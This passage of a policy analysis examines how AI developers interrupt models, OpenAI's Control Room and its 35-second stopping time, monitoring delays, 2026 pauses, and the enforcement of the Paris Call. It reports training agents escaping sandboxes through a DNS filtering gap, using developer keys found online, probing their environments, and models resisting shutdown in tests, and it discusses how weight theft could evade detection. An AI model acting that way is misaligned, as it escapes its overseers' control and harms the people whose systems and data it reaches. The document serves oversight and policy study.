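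The figure also measures only the model's output. A program that the model has already started may keep running without further output from the model. OpenAI runs such programs in sandboxes and virtual machines, which should make them easier to find and end, but ending them takes a separate step.

Control Room is a backup for when isolation fails. In the 18 November document, OpenAI says the July incident showed that it could not contain highly capable models by isolation alone, and it does not claim that its isolated environments are impossible to breach, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI has its own models try to escape from these environments. If a research model does reach the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically.

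The other large signatories' mechanisms for interrupting models are harder to judge. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework contain no promise to maintain one, and Mistral's launch posts for Large 4 are mainly about what the model can do. The companies may have described their tools elsewhere. All three can almost certainly stop their own servers, and Anthropic showed in June that it could cut off every user of a released model. But stopping a server is a low standard, and a useful comparison with OpenAI would cover how long a stop takes, which jobs it affects, and what happens if the switch breaks.

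### How much can happen in 35 seconds

Thirty-five seconds is a short time for a person, but a large group of agents can do a lot in it. Assume that:

- one job runs 1,000 agents in parallel
- each agent writes 100 tokens a second without a break
- the stop takes the full 35 seconds for all of them

The agents would then produce 1,000 × 100 × 35 = 3.5 million tokens after the order to stop, or about 2.6 million words at roughly three-quarters of a word per token. Each agent would write 3,500 tokens. If a command and the reasoning before it take 100 tokens, each agent could issue 35 more commands, for a total of 35,000.

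This total is probably too high for a job of that size, because agents spend much of their time waiting for programs to finish. Cached permissions also presumably expire at different moments, and if they expire evenly over the 35 seconds, the total falls by half. But some jobs are much bigger. OpenAI used 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, and at the assumed rate they would write 35 million tokens before stopping.

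The amount of text is only a rough guide to the harm. Most of the 35,000 commands would probably be harmless, but a single command can delete a database. No stopping time is short enough to prevent that, so a company also has to limit what its agents can access.

### Why noticing may take longer than stopping

The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitor gives the order. In August, OpenAI described its targets for the time before the order. It aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that the alert was a false alarm. If they couldn't, they should pause the activity.

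If each step takes the full 30 minutes, the thousand agents write 360 million tokens before the order and 3.5 million after it. Cutting the stopping time from 35 seconds to zero would reduce the total by about 1 percent. Noticing the problem one minute earlier would reduce it by 6 million tokens, more than stopping the agents instantly would.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, so OpenAI beat its target for noticing. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot. The right-hand column below applies those times to the imaginary thousand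 agents, not to the September run, which was a different size.

| Step | Time taken | Tokens from 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the alert, 20 September | Up to 15 minutes | Up to 90 million |
| Acknowledging it | 3 minutes | 18 million |
| Stopping the run by hand | 2.5 hours | 900 million |
| Stopping a job through Control Room | Up to 35 seconds | Up to 3.5 million |

Most of OpenAI's delay in September came after it had noticed the problem. Control Room, which OpenAI announced seven weeks later, addresses this part of the delay. If it works as OpenAI describes, the main remaining delay will be the quarter of an hour before the alert.

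The July incident was much worse in this respect. Not For Private Gain reports that models in training had unauthorised internet access from about late May. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI started treating the matter as a security incident on 5 July, a day after the package service the agents were using became unstable and stopped. A faster switch would not have helped in the weeks before, because nobody had decided to use one.

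Problems of this kind are hard to notice because the warning signs are ambiguous. An agent that contacts an outside website may be escaping, or it may be doing what somebody asked. In training, models also take a huge number of actions that no person reviews. Monitoring them takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much as the model output it monitors, so a company short of chips will be tempted to monitor less.

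False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 jobs a day and wrongly flags 1 percent of them. If every flag stops a job, engineers lose 100 good jobs a day, and they will soon demand a less sensitive monitor, which will also be slower to detect real problems. If a pause loses only a few minutes of work, a company can stop a job first and investigate afterwards, but if every stop ruined a run, staff would want to be sure before acting. This is perhaps the best reason to build a good pause function as well as a shutdown.

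Stopping time becomes more important as monitors get faster. OpenAI's first line of detectors inspects a model's internal activity at every token. If such a detector could reliably recognise an attack within a second and order the stop itself, the 35-second stopping time would be nearly the whole delay. OpenAI's plan to shorten it is therefore worthwhile, even if it would have made little difference in July.

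### What an interruption cannot reach

A developer can't interrupt a model running on stolen weights, just as it can't interrupt downloaded copies of an open-weight model. A thief would run the model on a separate inference engine, which would not need permission from Control Room. The developer's best chance is to interrupt the theft. Weights of half a terabyte, about the size of a compact version of Mistral Large 4, would take about 67 minutes to copy over a connection limited to one gigabit per second, and about 11 hours at a tenth of that speed. Deliberately slowing the connection out of the building therefore gives the security team more time to notice. A thief could compress the weights or send them in small pieces over weeks, so the speed limit helps only if somebody also monitors the total amount of data sent out.

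Stopping a model also doesn't undo what it has already done. In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used developer keys they found online to get data from the US Census Bureau, and had reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere, according to TechSpot. Shutting down the agents doesn't recall the copies. This information was not secret, but copies of a leaked medical file couldn't be recalled that way either. A company with good logs and backups can reverse some actions, such as changes to its own code, but it can't unsend an email and may not get a payment back.

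Other services may depend on the model, and some of them may be safety measures. A business can prepare by keeping a second model ready and occasionally testing the changeover. The developer has a similar problem with its own security, because OpenAI expects models "to soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". If the same model runs both the defender and the misbehaving agent, shutting it down everywhere also removes the defender. It would be prudent to run the monitors on a separate model that can be shut down independently.

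Some models have also acted to avoid shutdown in tests, so a mechanism deserves more trust if it works without the model's cooperation.

### Evidence that a mechanism works

OpenAI's engineers may have measured the figure of 35 seconds in practice or calculated it as a limit from the cache. The difference matters because OpenAI also had an automatic shutdown in September, and it failed when it was needed.

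A realistic drill would be better evidence. The company would stop a real job without telling the engineers on duty when, and record the time of each step: the alert, the decision, the last output, the end of the last program, and the last credential being disabled. It should publish the slowest result as well as the average, because the average could be 20 seconds even if one job in five hundred ran for an hour. In a second kind of drill, the company would break the switch on purpose to check whether output stops when Control Room is down. The company should also test restarting, because staff who fear losing a month of work will be slow to stop a job.

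A few successful drills are weak evidence that a mechanism is reliable. If it works 20 times in a row, we can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 14 percent. Lowering that bound to 1 percent takes about 300 successes in a row. These figures also assume that the drills are independent of each other and resemble a real emergency, which may involve a model that is actively causing trouble. Automated drills on small jobs could reach such numbers fairly easily. Large, disruptive drills will always be rare, so it makes sense to do both.

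The company also has to show that the mechanism covers everything it runs, because Control Room can only stop the jobs it is connected to. An auditor could compare Control Room's list of jobs with the chips in use, and ask about any chip running an unlisted job. For internal use, the equivalent is a list of every agent's credentials and who can revoke them. For released models, it is a list of the partners that host them, with a stopping time for each.

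An outsider's confirmation that a model can be interrupted is stronger evidence if the outsider chooses which job to stop and when. None of the four embedded assessments at OpenAI focuses mainly on interruption. Transluce and OpenAI could add an unannounced drill to the fuller assessment they plan for early 2027. Publishing how long the jobs took to stop would reveal very little that an attacker could use.

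## Who decides to interrupt a model, and the interruptions of 2026

Even if a company's shutdown mechanism works in every drill, someone still has to decide to use it. The Call doesn't specify what should trigger an interruption or who should order it, so a signatory can leave the decision to monitoring software, an engineer on duty, its executives or a board committee. A government can also make the decision for the company, as the US government did with Anthropic in June 2026.

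### The possible deciders

Only monitoring software is fast enough to interrupt an agent that issues a command every second, and a launch date doesn't influence its decisions. But it makes mistakes, and nobody can reason with it. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it warned that the model's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In ChatGPT or Codex, the user might be able to review the flagged action, but a task running through the API would stop. That is tolerable for a coding job that can be restarted, but much less so for a task that a company's customer service depends on.

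An engineer on duty can look at the context and see, for example, that an agent is contacting an outside server because a colleague asked it to. But stopping an expensive run on a suspicion takes courage, particularly for a junior employee working at night. Under the sensible approach OpenAI adopted in August, staff should pause the activity unless they can show that a serious alert is false. OpenAI alerts the safety, security and research teams together, so the researchers who want results don't decide alone.

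Engineers can also get used to strange behaviour. In one training run before the Hugging Face incident, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A rule about alerts doesn't help if engineers see such behaviour every day and nobody raises an alert.

Executives can stop everything at once, including a product launch, but they have the strongest reasons not to. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, found it hard to imagine investors staying calm if OpenAI had already been listed when it announced its pause that month.

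A board committee is less tied to launch schedules, so it may be a better judge of when to end a long pause. It can do little in the first hour because directors need time to convene, and after that it relies mostly on what executives tell it. OpenAI's board can reverse the leadership's decisions under the Preparedness Framework, but the company did not mention the board when it announced its August pause.

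A government can stop all competing developers at once, and it doesn't lose sales by doing so. But officials usually know less about a model than its developer does, and they may have political motives. Anthropic wrote in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

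The technology investor David Sacks mocked Amodei's views on regulation as a wish for a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That seems right for rules on releasing a model. Sacks has more of a point about emergencies, since an official who needs a week to review a case can't do much about an agent that is already out of control.

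A company can set different rules for who may stop a model and who may restart it. It could let the monitoring software or any engineer on duty stop a model without permission, but require executives, and perhaps an outsider, to approve the restart. A mistaken stop usually wastes some hours of work, while a mistaken restart may let the same problem happen again. The pledge would also allow a signatory to do the reverse, letting only the chief executive stop a model and anybody restart it.

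### The interruptions compared

The three largest interruptions of 2026 all happened before the companies signed the Call.

| | Anthropic, June | OpenAI, announced in August | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A report of a way around one model's safeguards | The Hugging Face incident and evidence about Astra | An agent in training reached the internet |
| Decider | US Commerce Department; Anthropic chose to cut off everyone | OpenAI | OpenAI |
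| Scope | Two released models | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models |
| Length | 18 days until the government lifted the controls | Two weeks, longer for some work | Up to 11 days |
| Cost | No figure | "Great cost and delays", no figure | "Real competitive cost", no figure |
| Conditions for resuming | More safeguards and the government's consent | Stronger isolation and monitoring | Proof that the gap was closed, and more attack tests |
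| When the public learned of it | The same night | Mostly afterwards | While it was in force |

### Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June

On Friday 12 June, three days after Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department barred the company from giving foreigners access to the models. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled them for everybody late that night. According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards (MLex, *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026).

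The government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access, but Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so everyone else lost access too. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), so it affected internal use. A company with more precise controls could have kept serving Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality.

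On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that exporting the models no longer required a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had added safeguards in the meantime (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*). Access returned from 1 July. Fable 5 came back gradually, and Anthropic had the older Opus 4.8 take over some routine tasks, including coding and debugging (RANE, 2026). Anthropic said it could release Mythos 5 to American organisations.

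Anthropic doesn't seem to have published the cost of the withdrawal. It was probably lower than if an established model had been withdrawn for the same time, because customers had had only a few days to build on these two models.

It is harder to say what standard the models had to meet before they could return. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, writes that the Trump administration was restricting and releasing advanced models with few rules and little transparency. The administration also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A company deciding whether to trust a government with such orders may worry more about the lack of clear rules than about the government's power to give them.

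### The pause that OpenAI announced in August

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. The announcement used the past tense, so the pause was evidently over. Shepparton News reported that the company did not answer questions about when the pause had begun.

OpenAI's two-week pause in training probably began in July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, by the end of that month, Altman had said the Hugging Face incident forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* also places the pause after the incident. The company only determined on 7 August that Astra might have Critical hacking abilities, so that finding is unlikely to have started the pause, although the announcement presents it as one of two reasons for slowing down.

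The order of events matters because OpenAI's framework has a rule for halting Critical models but none for break-ins. If the break-in was the trigger, OpenAI stopped voluntarily. The company made the trigger even less clear by telling reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", as Fortune (2026) reported.

Some work stopped for longer than two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until smaller runs could provide more evidence that the model would behave well. Many other Astra jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to safer environments, starting with safety and alignment work. OpenAI took the strictest measures with the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Nolan reports that the company "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access".

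This time OpenAI, not the government, decided to delay the release of Astra. The company "voluntarily informed" the administration of its decision, according to a White House official in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI had already handled a smaller case rather well. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), dated 20 July, describes how employees using a model built for long tasks saw failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused their access, turned the failures into new tests and started monitoring whole sequences of actions. It restored limited access once these repairs were done, which is a better rule than pausing for a fixed number of weeks.

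### OpenAI's pause in September

The September pause had a clearer trigger. On 20 September, an agent in training reached the internet through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. The company's safety case for the run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped the run and then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

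Other runs may well have relied on the same restrictions, so it made sense to stop them too. Of the three triggers, this is the easiest for an outsider to check. A company writes down in advance what has to be true for a run to be safe, and stops the run if that turns out to be false. OpenAI included a similar rule in the training guidelines it published eight days after the incident.

OpenAI resumed work on 1 October, after a pause of 11 days according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The wider pause may have been a few days shorter, since the company decided on it some time after stopping the first run. It had promised to confirm that the gap was closed and to attack its own systems again before resuming. OpenAI apparently judged for itself whether it had met these conditions.

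The company was more open than in August because it announced the pause and the conditions while the pause was still in force. The public may have waited longer to hear that the pause was over. Radar Digital's report on the restart is dated 24 October.

Altman and Brockman later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). They may be right, but without a figure nobody can tell whether the pause delayed OpenAI by a few days or made it lose its lead.

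### Anthropic's argument that it did not need to pause

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that it would not have to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. According to Axios, the company argued that these safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. This is reasonable, because a pause gives a company time to improve its safeguards, and a company whose safeguards are already good enough gains little from one.

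It is hard to know whether the safeguards are good enough. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions during tests. The models were deliberately run without their normal cyber safeguards, and in one case an outside tester had accidentally given them internet access. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about the safeguards on released models. They are better evidence that people don't always set up tests as they intended, which is a problem for an argument that depends on people following the safeguards.

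Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts depend on market pressures and on "how hard it is to verify alignment internally". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing means taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, not a fixed delay. Anthropic could accept Toner's definition and reply that it had already met the standard. Freedman's point is harder for Anthropic to answer, because the company was the main judge of its own success.

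Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote on 6 September that no lab, including OpenAI, had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Outlook Business. Two days later Jacob Coxon, a departing Anthropic researcher, wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

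On 1 September, Anthropic disclosed that after the July incidents it had paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own cyber tests. It had also stopped using riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and some were still on hold, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic said it needed time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. OpenAI gave a very similar explanation for its own pause.

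Strictly speaking, Anthropic did not contradict itself, because its August argument was about whether its models had become too capable for work on them to continue, while the pauses concerned particular tests and training environments. But some of those environments were almost certainly on hold when Anthropic made its argument, which few readers would have guessed.

Anthropic was more specific than OpenAI about what it set aside to do the work. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work. METR agreed to review the incidents independently.

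### Why companies hesitate to stop alone

The usual explanation is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would both prefer a slower race. Each can take the lead by continuing if the other stops, and would fall behind by stopping if the other continues. Each is therefore better off continuing whatever the other does, so neither slows down.

Anthropic used this reasoning in February when it dropped its promise to pause. It made a similar point in a later report that called for leading labs to coordinate a slowdown or pause, according to Fudan University. It argued that a lab that stopped alone would lose ground technically and commercially and would not achieve its wider safety aims.

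OpenAI nevertheless paused some of its work unilaterally twice in 2026. It released Astra 16 days after announcing the first pause, so it is unlikely to have fallen far behind. A pause can also help a company compete by helping it keep researchers. Freedman thought more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei and Pachocki signed it, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. The signatories were especially worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

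The signatories asked Washington to back international work on the technical means and rules that a deliberate slowdown would require, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signatories don't want a pause, but want the option of one with a third party's support.

Verification by a neutral body would address the dilemma, because a company could stop without taking its rivals' word that they had stopped too. The statement also matters because senior people at Meta and Google supported this request, although neither company signed the Paris Call. Like the Call, however, the statement leaves open what would trigger a slowdown and who would order it.

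### OpenAI's shared limits and Anthropic's answer

In Pachocki's essay of 22 November, OpenAI suggested a limit based on perplexity as a possible trigger for interrupting a model. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text before the model goes through later stages of training, and a lower value means better predictions. OpenAI measures it on internal code that it keeps out of the training data, and tracks its logarithm, called the loss.

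According to The Rupture Brief, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems when it fell to about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, which is roughly like going from 2.7 equally likely options to 2.1. Under Pachocki's plan, labs would not cross a first limit until their monitoring had reached a concrete milestone.

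On 30 November, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits could loosen as safeguards improve, and labs would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each limit, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026).

Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss figures and two objections. He said that each lab tests on its own code, so nobody can compare the scores, and that a limit on this early stage would encourage labs to do more reinforcement learning instead, which "may be a more dangerous path". His example was two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. A limit based on loss would have treated them the same, because both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 respectively on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities.

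Labs could solve the first problem fairly easily by having an outsider run the same secret test on every model. The second is more serious and seems to rule out perplexity as the only measure, but shared limits would still be possible because they could also use tests of what the finished model can do. Kaplan's post also includes evaluators working inside the labs. The Rupture Brief points out that neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks, so a company could cross the limit and say it hadn't.

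Competition law is another obstacle, since an agreement among rivals to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit, according to TechSpot. This is presumably one reason Anthropic asks for a "lawful" mechanism. Legislation would avoid the problem, and OpenAI says it wants Congress to set mandatory safety requirements based on capabilities. It also plans to work on voluntary standards with other labs whether or not the government supports them.

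Even if the labs agreed on limits, those limits would mainly affect whether a company trains the next, stronger model. An agent that has just found a hole in the network may be well below every limit, so the interruption pledge would still need its own triggers.

### How far the decision rested with the developers

The cases are good evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI can stop their models. Between them, the two companies interrupted training, internal use and released products, and the work restarted without any obvious disaster. The cases are weaker evidence that the companies can stop models quickly, because the automatic shutdown failed in September and people took hours to stop that run. They provide no evidence about whether Mistral, Microsoft or Cohere can stop their models.

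None of these cases involved a company voluntarily withdrawing a widely used model because it had become dangerous. That would be the hardest decision, since customers would notice within minutes. Anthropic has shown that it is technically able to withdraw such a model, but the government made the decision to do so.

In both of its pauses, OpenAI chose what triggered the pause, how much to stop and the conditions for resuming, and it apparently also judged when it had met those conditions. It may have decided well, and in September it stopped more than the one faulty run. But the pledge lets OpenAI make all of these decisions itself in the next incident too.

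## What follows if a signatory does not keep the pledges

The Call provides no procedure for dealing with a signatory that neglects its shutdown mechanism or keeps quiet about a known risk. The text that the Government of the Netherlands published doesn't arrange further meetings, set up a secretariat, or require companies to report on their progress. It also gives nobody the power to expel a company, although Sakana AI disappeared from the second list of signatories without public explanation.

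The closest thing to a follow-up body is the "cooperation mechanism" whose usefulness and scope the signatories want to explore. The phrase appears in a sentence about sharing information on serious incidents, so the mechanism, if created, may well be an alert system that does not hear complaints about companies. The signatories also see a role for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which grew out of a group of government AI safety institutes founded in 2024. The network could make test results easier to compare between countries, which would help anyone checking compliance with the disclosure pledge, but it has no power over a company that refuses to be tested.

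### British plans for the G20

The most concrete plan for follow-up is the British government's plan to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, reported in Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). That fits Burnham's promise to put AI at the top of the group's agenda, but the G20 would still be far from agreeing on a standard.

The G20 includes the United States and China, which did not sign the Call. But it works by consensus, so either country could block a text. G20 leaders are also very unlikely to criticise a company by name. They might more realistically endorse a common format for disclosing risks. National authorities could then recognise that format as a standard, and the Call's promise of strict compliance would apply to it. G20 leaders usually meet late in the year, so this would probably take until the end of 2027 or longer.

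### The objection from CeSIA

According to Stanciuc, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) complained that the Call lacks effective means of enforcement. CeSIA is an independent non-profit in Paris that advises policymakers and does technical research on major AI risks.

CeSIA's earlier campaigns indicate what enforcement it would consider adequate. In September 2025 it helped launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, with robust enforcement. In the press release, CeSIA (2025) argued that "fragmented national efforts will not be sufficient" and that only an international agreement could ensure safety. The Paris Call came seven weeks before that deadline and contains no red lines.

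In CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*, the group reported on a survey in which large majorities of French people, across the political spectrum, supported four measures. The Call touches on most of them, but in weaker terms:

| Measure in the survey | What the signatories agreed in Paris |
|---|---|
| International red lines | A common framework for evaluation, with no limit that a model must not pass |
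| Mandatory independent audits | Outside evaluation under recognised national standards; otherwise only where appropriate |
| Stronger legal liability for AI providers | Policy makers recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information |

CeSIA also complained in that article that Macron had promised acceleration at the February 2025 summit, without significant progress on international coordination on risks. By that measure the Call is an improvement, since Macron has persuaded several governments and leading developers to sign a text about those risks.

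The lack of shared limits affects enforcement as well as safety. As long as each company sets its own thresholds, critics can accuse it only of breaking its own rules, which it can rewrite. A shared limit would also specify when to interrupt a model, which the interruption pledge does not. A limit on general capability would be hard to agree on, as the argument between OpenAI and Anthropic over perplexity shows. A ban on models copying themselves to outside computers without permission would be easier to define, and investigators could often establish whether a model had done so.

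### What supporters of the Call can reply

No signatory or supporter seems to have answered CeSIA directly, but some have made arguments elsewhere that could serve as a reply. Macron ended his post on X by calling for safety "garantie par l'engagement de chacun" (guaranteed by everyone's commitment). This is a weak answer, because CeSIA is worried about what happens when somebody breaks that commitment.

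In the text on the Élysée's website, the signatories describe their ambition as laying "the necessary foundations for safe adoption", and place the Call in a series of efforts that includes a UN Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September. An unenforceable first step can be worth taking if it makes a binding second step easier, but this argument will lose force if the second step doesn't come.

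LawZero's position is probably close to this. Its founder, Yoshua Bengio, also signed the appeal for red lines, so he evidently sees no contradiction in supporting a weak text now and wanting a strong one later. SaferAI, another supporter, has given companies' safety frameworks very low marks, so it probably didn't endorse the Call because it trusts companies to police themselves.

OpenAI had conceded much of CeSIA's point two months before the signing. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote for the company that AI-accelerated development of AI "demands more than voluntary commitments". He admitted that leading laboratories "largely set their own rules" on the most serious risks, and wanted Congress to replace this system with mandatory requirements. He also wanted companies to be required to notify an organisation promptly if a model under development breaks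 into that organisation's systems and gains access to protected data.

Companies often support regulation in general and oppose particular bills, as OpenAI did with SB 1047. Lehane's endorsement of four California bills by number is therefore better evidence of support, especially as OpenAI had previously declined to support some of them. One would set up a process for designating qualified, independent bodies to assess AI risks. Another would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence. As he describes them, none of the four would require a shutdown mechanism. OpenAI also wants federal safety rules to apply only to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories", which might exclude several of the Paris signatories.

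Companies have continued to make voluntary promises. In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among those that joined an accord with President Trump to strengthen self-monitoring of AI models, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Les géants de la tech et Trump signent un accord*. The headline of Euronews' *Les géants de l'IA signent à la Maison-Blanche un accord "moral" d'autocontrôle* (2026) calls the accord "moral". Google and Meta signed it but not the Paris Call, so they evidently don't object to voluntary pledges in principle.

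### How well companies kept earlier pledges

The record of earlier pledges mostly supports CeSIA, though companies kept some of them. Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI were among sixteen companies that made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, most of them in 2023. Their commitments included having their models tested, reporting publicly on capabilities and limitations, and protecting unreleased weights from theft.

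*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored each company's public disclosures using a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On the security of model weights, the average was only 17%. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero there, so the other five must have averaged a little over half.

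These scores measure public evidence rather than conduct, so a company that guards its weights well but tells nobody about it gets a zero. The result is still a bad sign for the interruption pledge, which also concerns internal systems that outsiders rarely see and that companies have security reasons not to describe. Unless signatories volunteer evidence, a similar study of the Paris Call might be unable to distinguish a company with an excellent shutdown mechanism from one with none.

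Compliance with the Seoul commitments is easier to check, because each company had to publish a safety framework. Ten of the original sixteen signatories are on METR's list of companies that have done so. Mistral is not, and it does not seem to have faced any consequences. No government publicly penalised it, and France's president later hosted the meeting where it signed the next pledge.

A published framework may also be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a SaferAI paper, scored the twelve frameworks between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have scored 52%. The criteria come from risk management in safety-critical industries and are stricter than what companies accepted in Seoul, so a low score does not in itself show a broken promise. But the paper also found that companies generally failed to specify the capability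 thresholds at which they would pause development. That comes much closer to a breach, because the companies had promised in Seoul to say when risks would become intolerable.

Politicians have occasionally pressed a company to keep its pledges. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its safety documentation until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. The dispute brought Google bad publicity but no formal penalty.

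Both studies date from 2025, before California's SB 53 took effect and before the European Commission could enforce its rules on general-purpose models. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have also published new or revised frameworks since then. A new scoring might well find more disclosure, partly because the law now requires it. It would also have to account for Anthropic's decision to drop its unconditional promise to pause. Companies seem to keep promises to publish more reliably than promises that could make them fall behind competitors.

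### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Neither study tested whether companies obey their own frameworks. That question came up in February 2026, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework.

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework required. These safeguards are meant to prevent a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Under SB 53, a breach of the framework could also violate the law.

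OpenAI denied this and said it was confident it had complied. It called the wording of its framework "ambiguous". In the safety report it released with the model, it interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that its internal experts agreed. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

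Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

The argument about timing is perhaps the most convincing. Even if OpenAI's reading was reasonable, a company that explains its rule only when it releases the model is interpreting the rule in its own case. The argument about autonomy is less conclusive, because a model can do well on a benchmark of long tasks and still fail in messier work. But when a company cannot measure the property that decides whether a safeguard applies, applying the safeguard is more cautious.

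The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. By early December, ten months later, no lawsuit or penalty seems to have become public. The Midas Project can't bring the case itself, because SB 53 lets only the attorney general seek penalties. An investigation may still be under way, so the lack of public action does not show that OpenAI complied with the law.

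OpenAI probably would not have broken either Paris pledge in this case. It disclosed the model's risk rating, its reading of the rule and the weakness of its tests. Nobody alleged that it could not shut the model down. The complaint was that OpenAI released a model without adequate safeguards, which the pledges do not forbid.

The dispute over OpenAI's framework shows how a company can defend itself when a rule is loosely worded. The pledges' terms "known risks" and "fail-safe" leave at least as much room for argument as the disputed passage in that framework. In the OpenAI case, the Midas Project could at least appeal to an official with the power to investigate.

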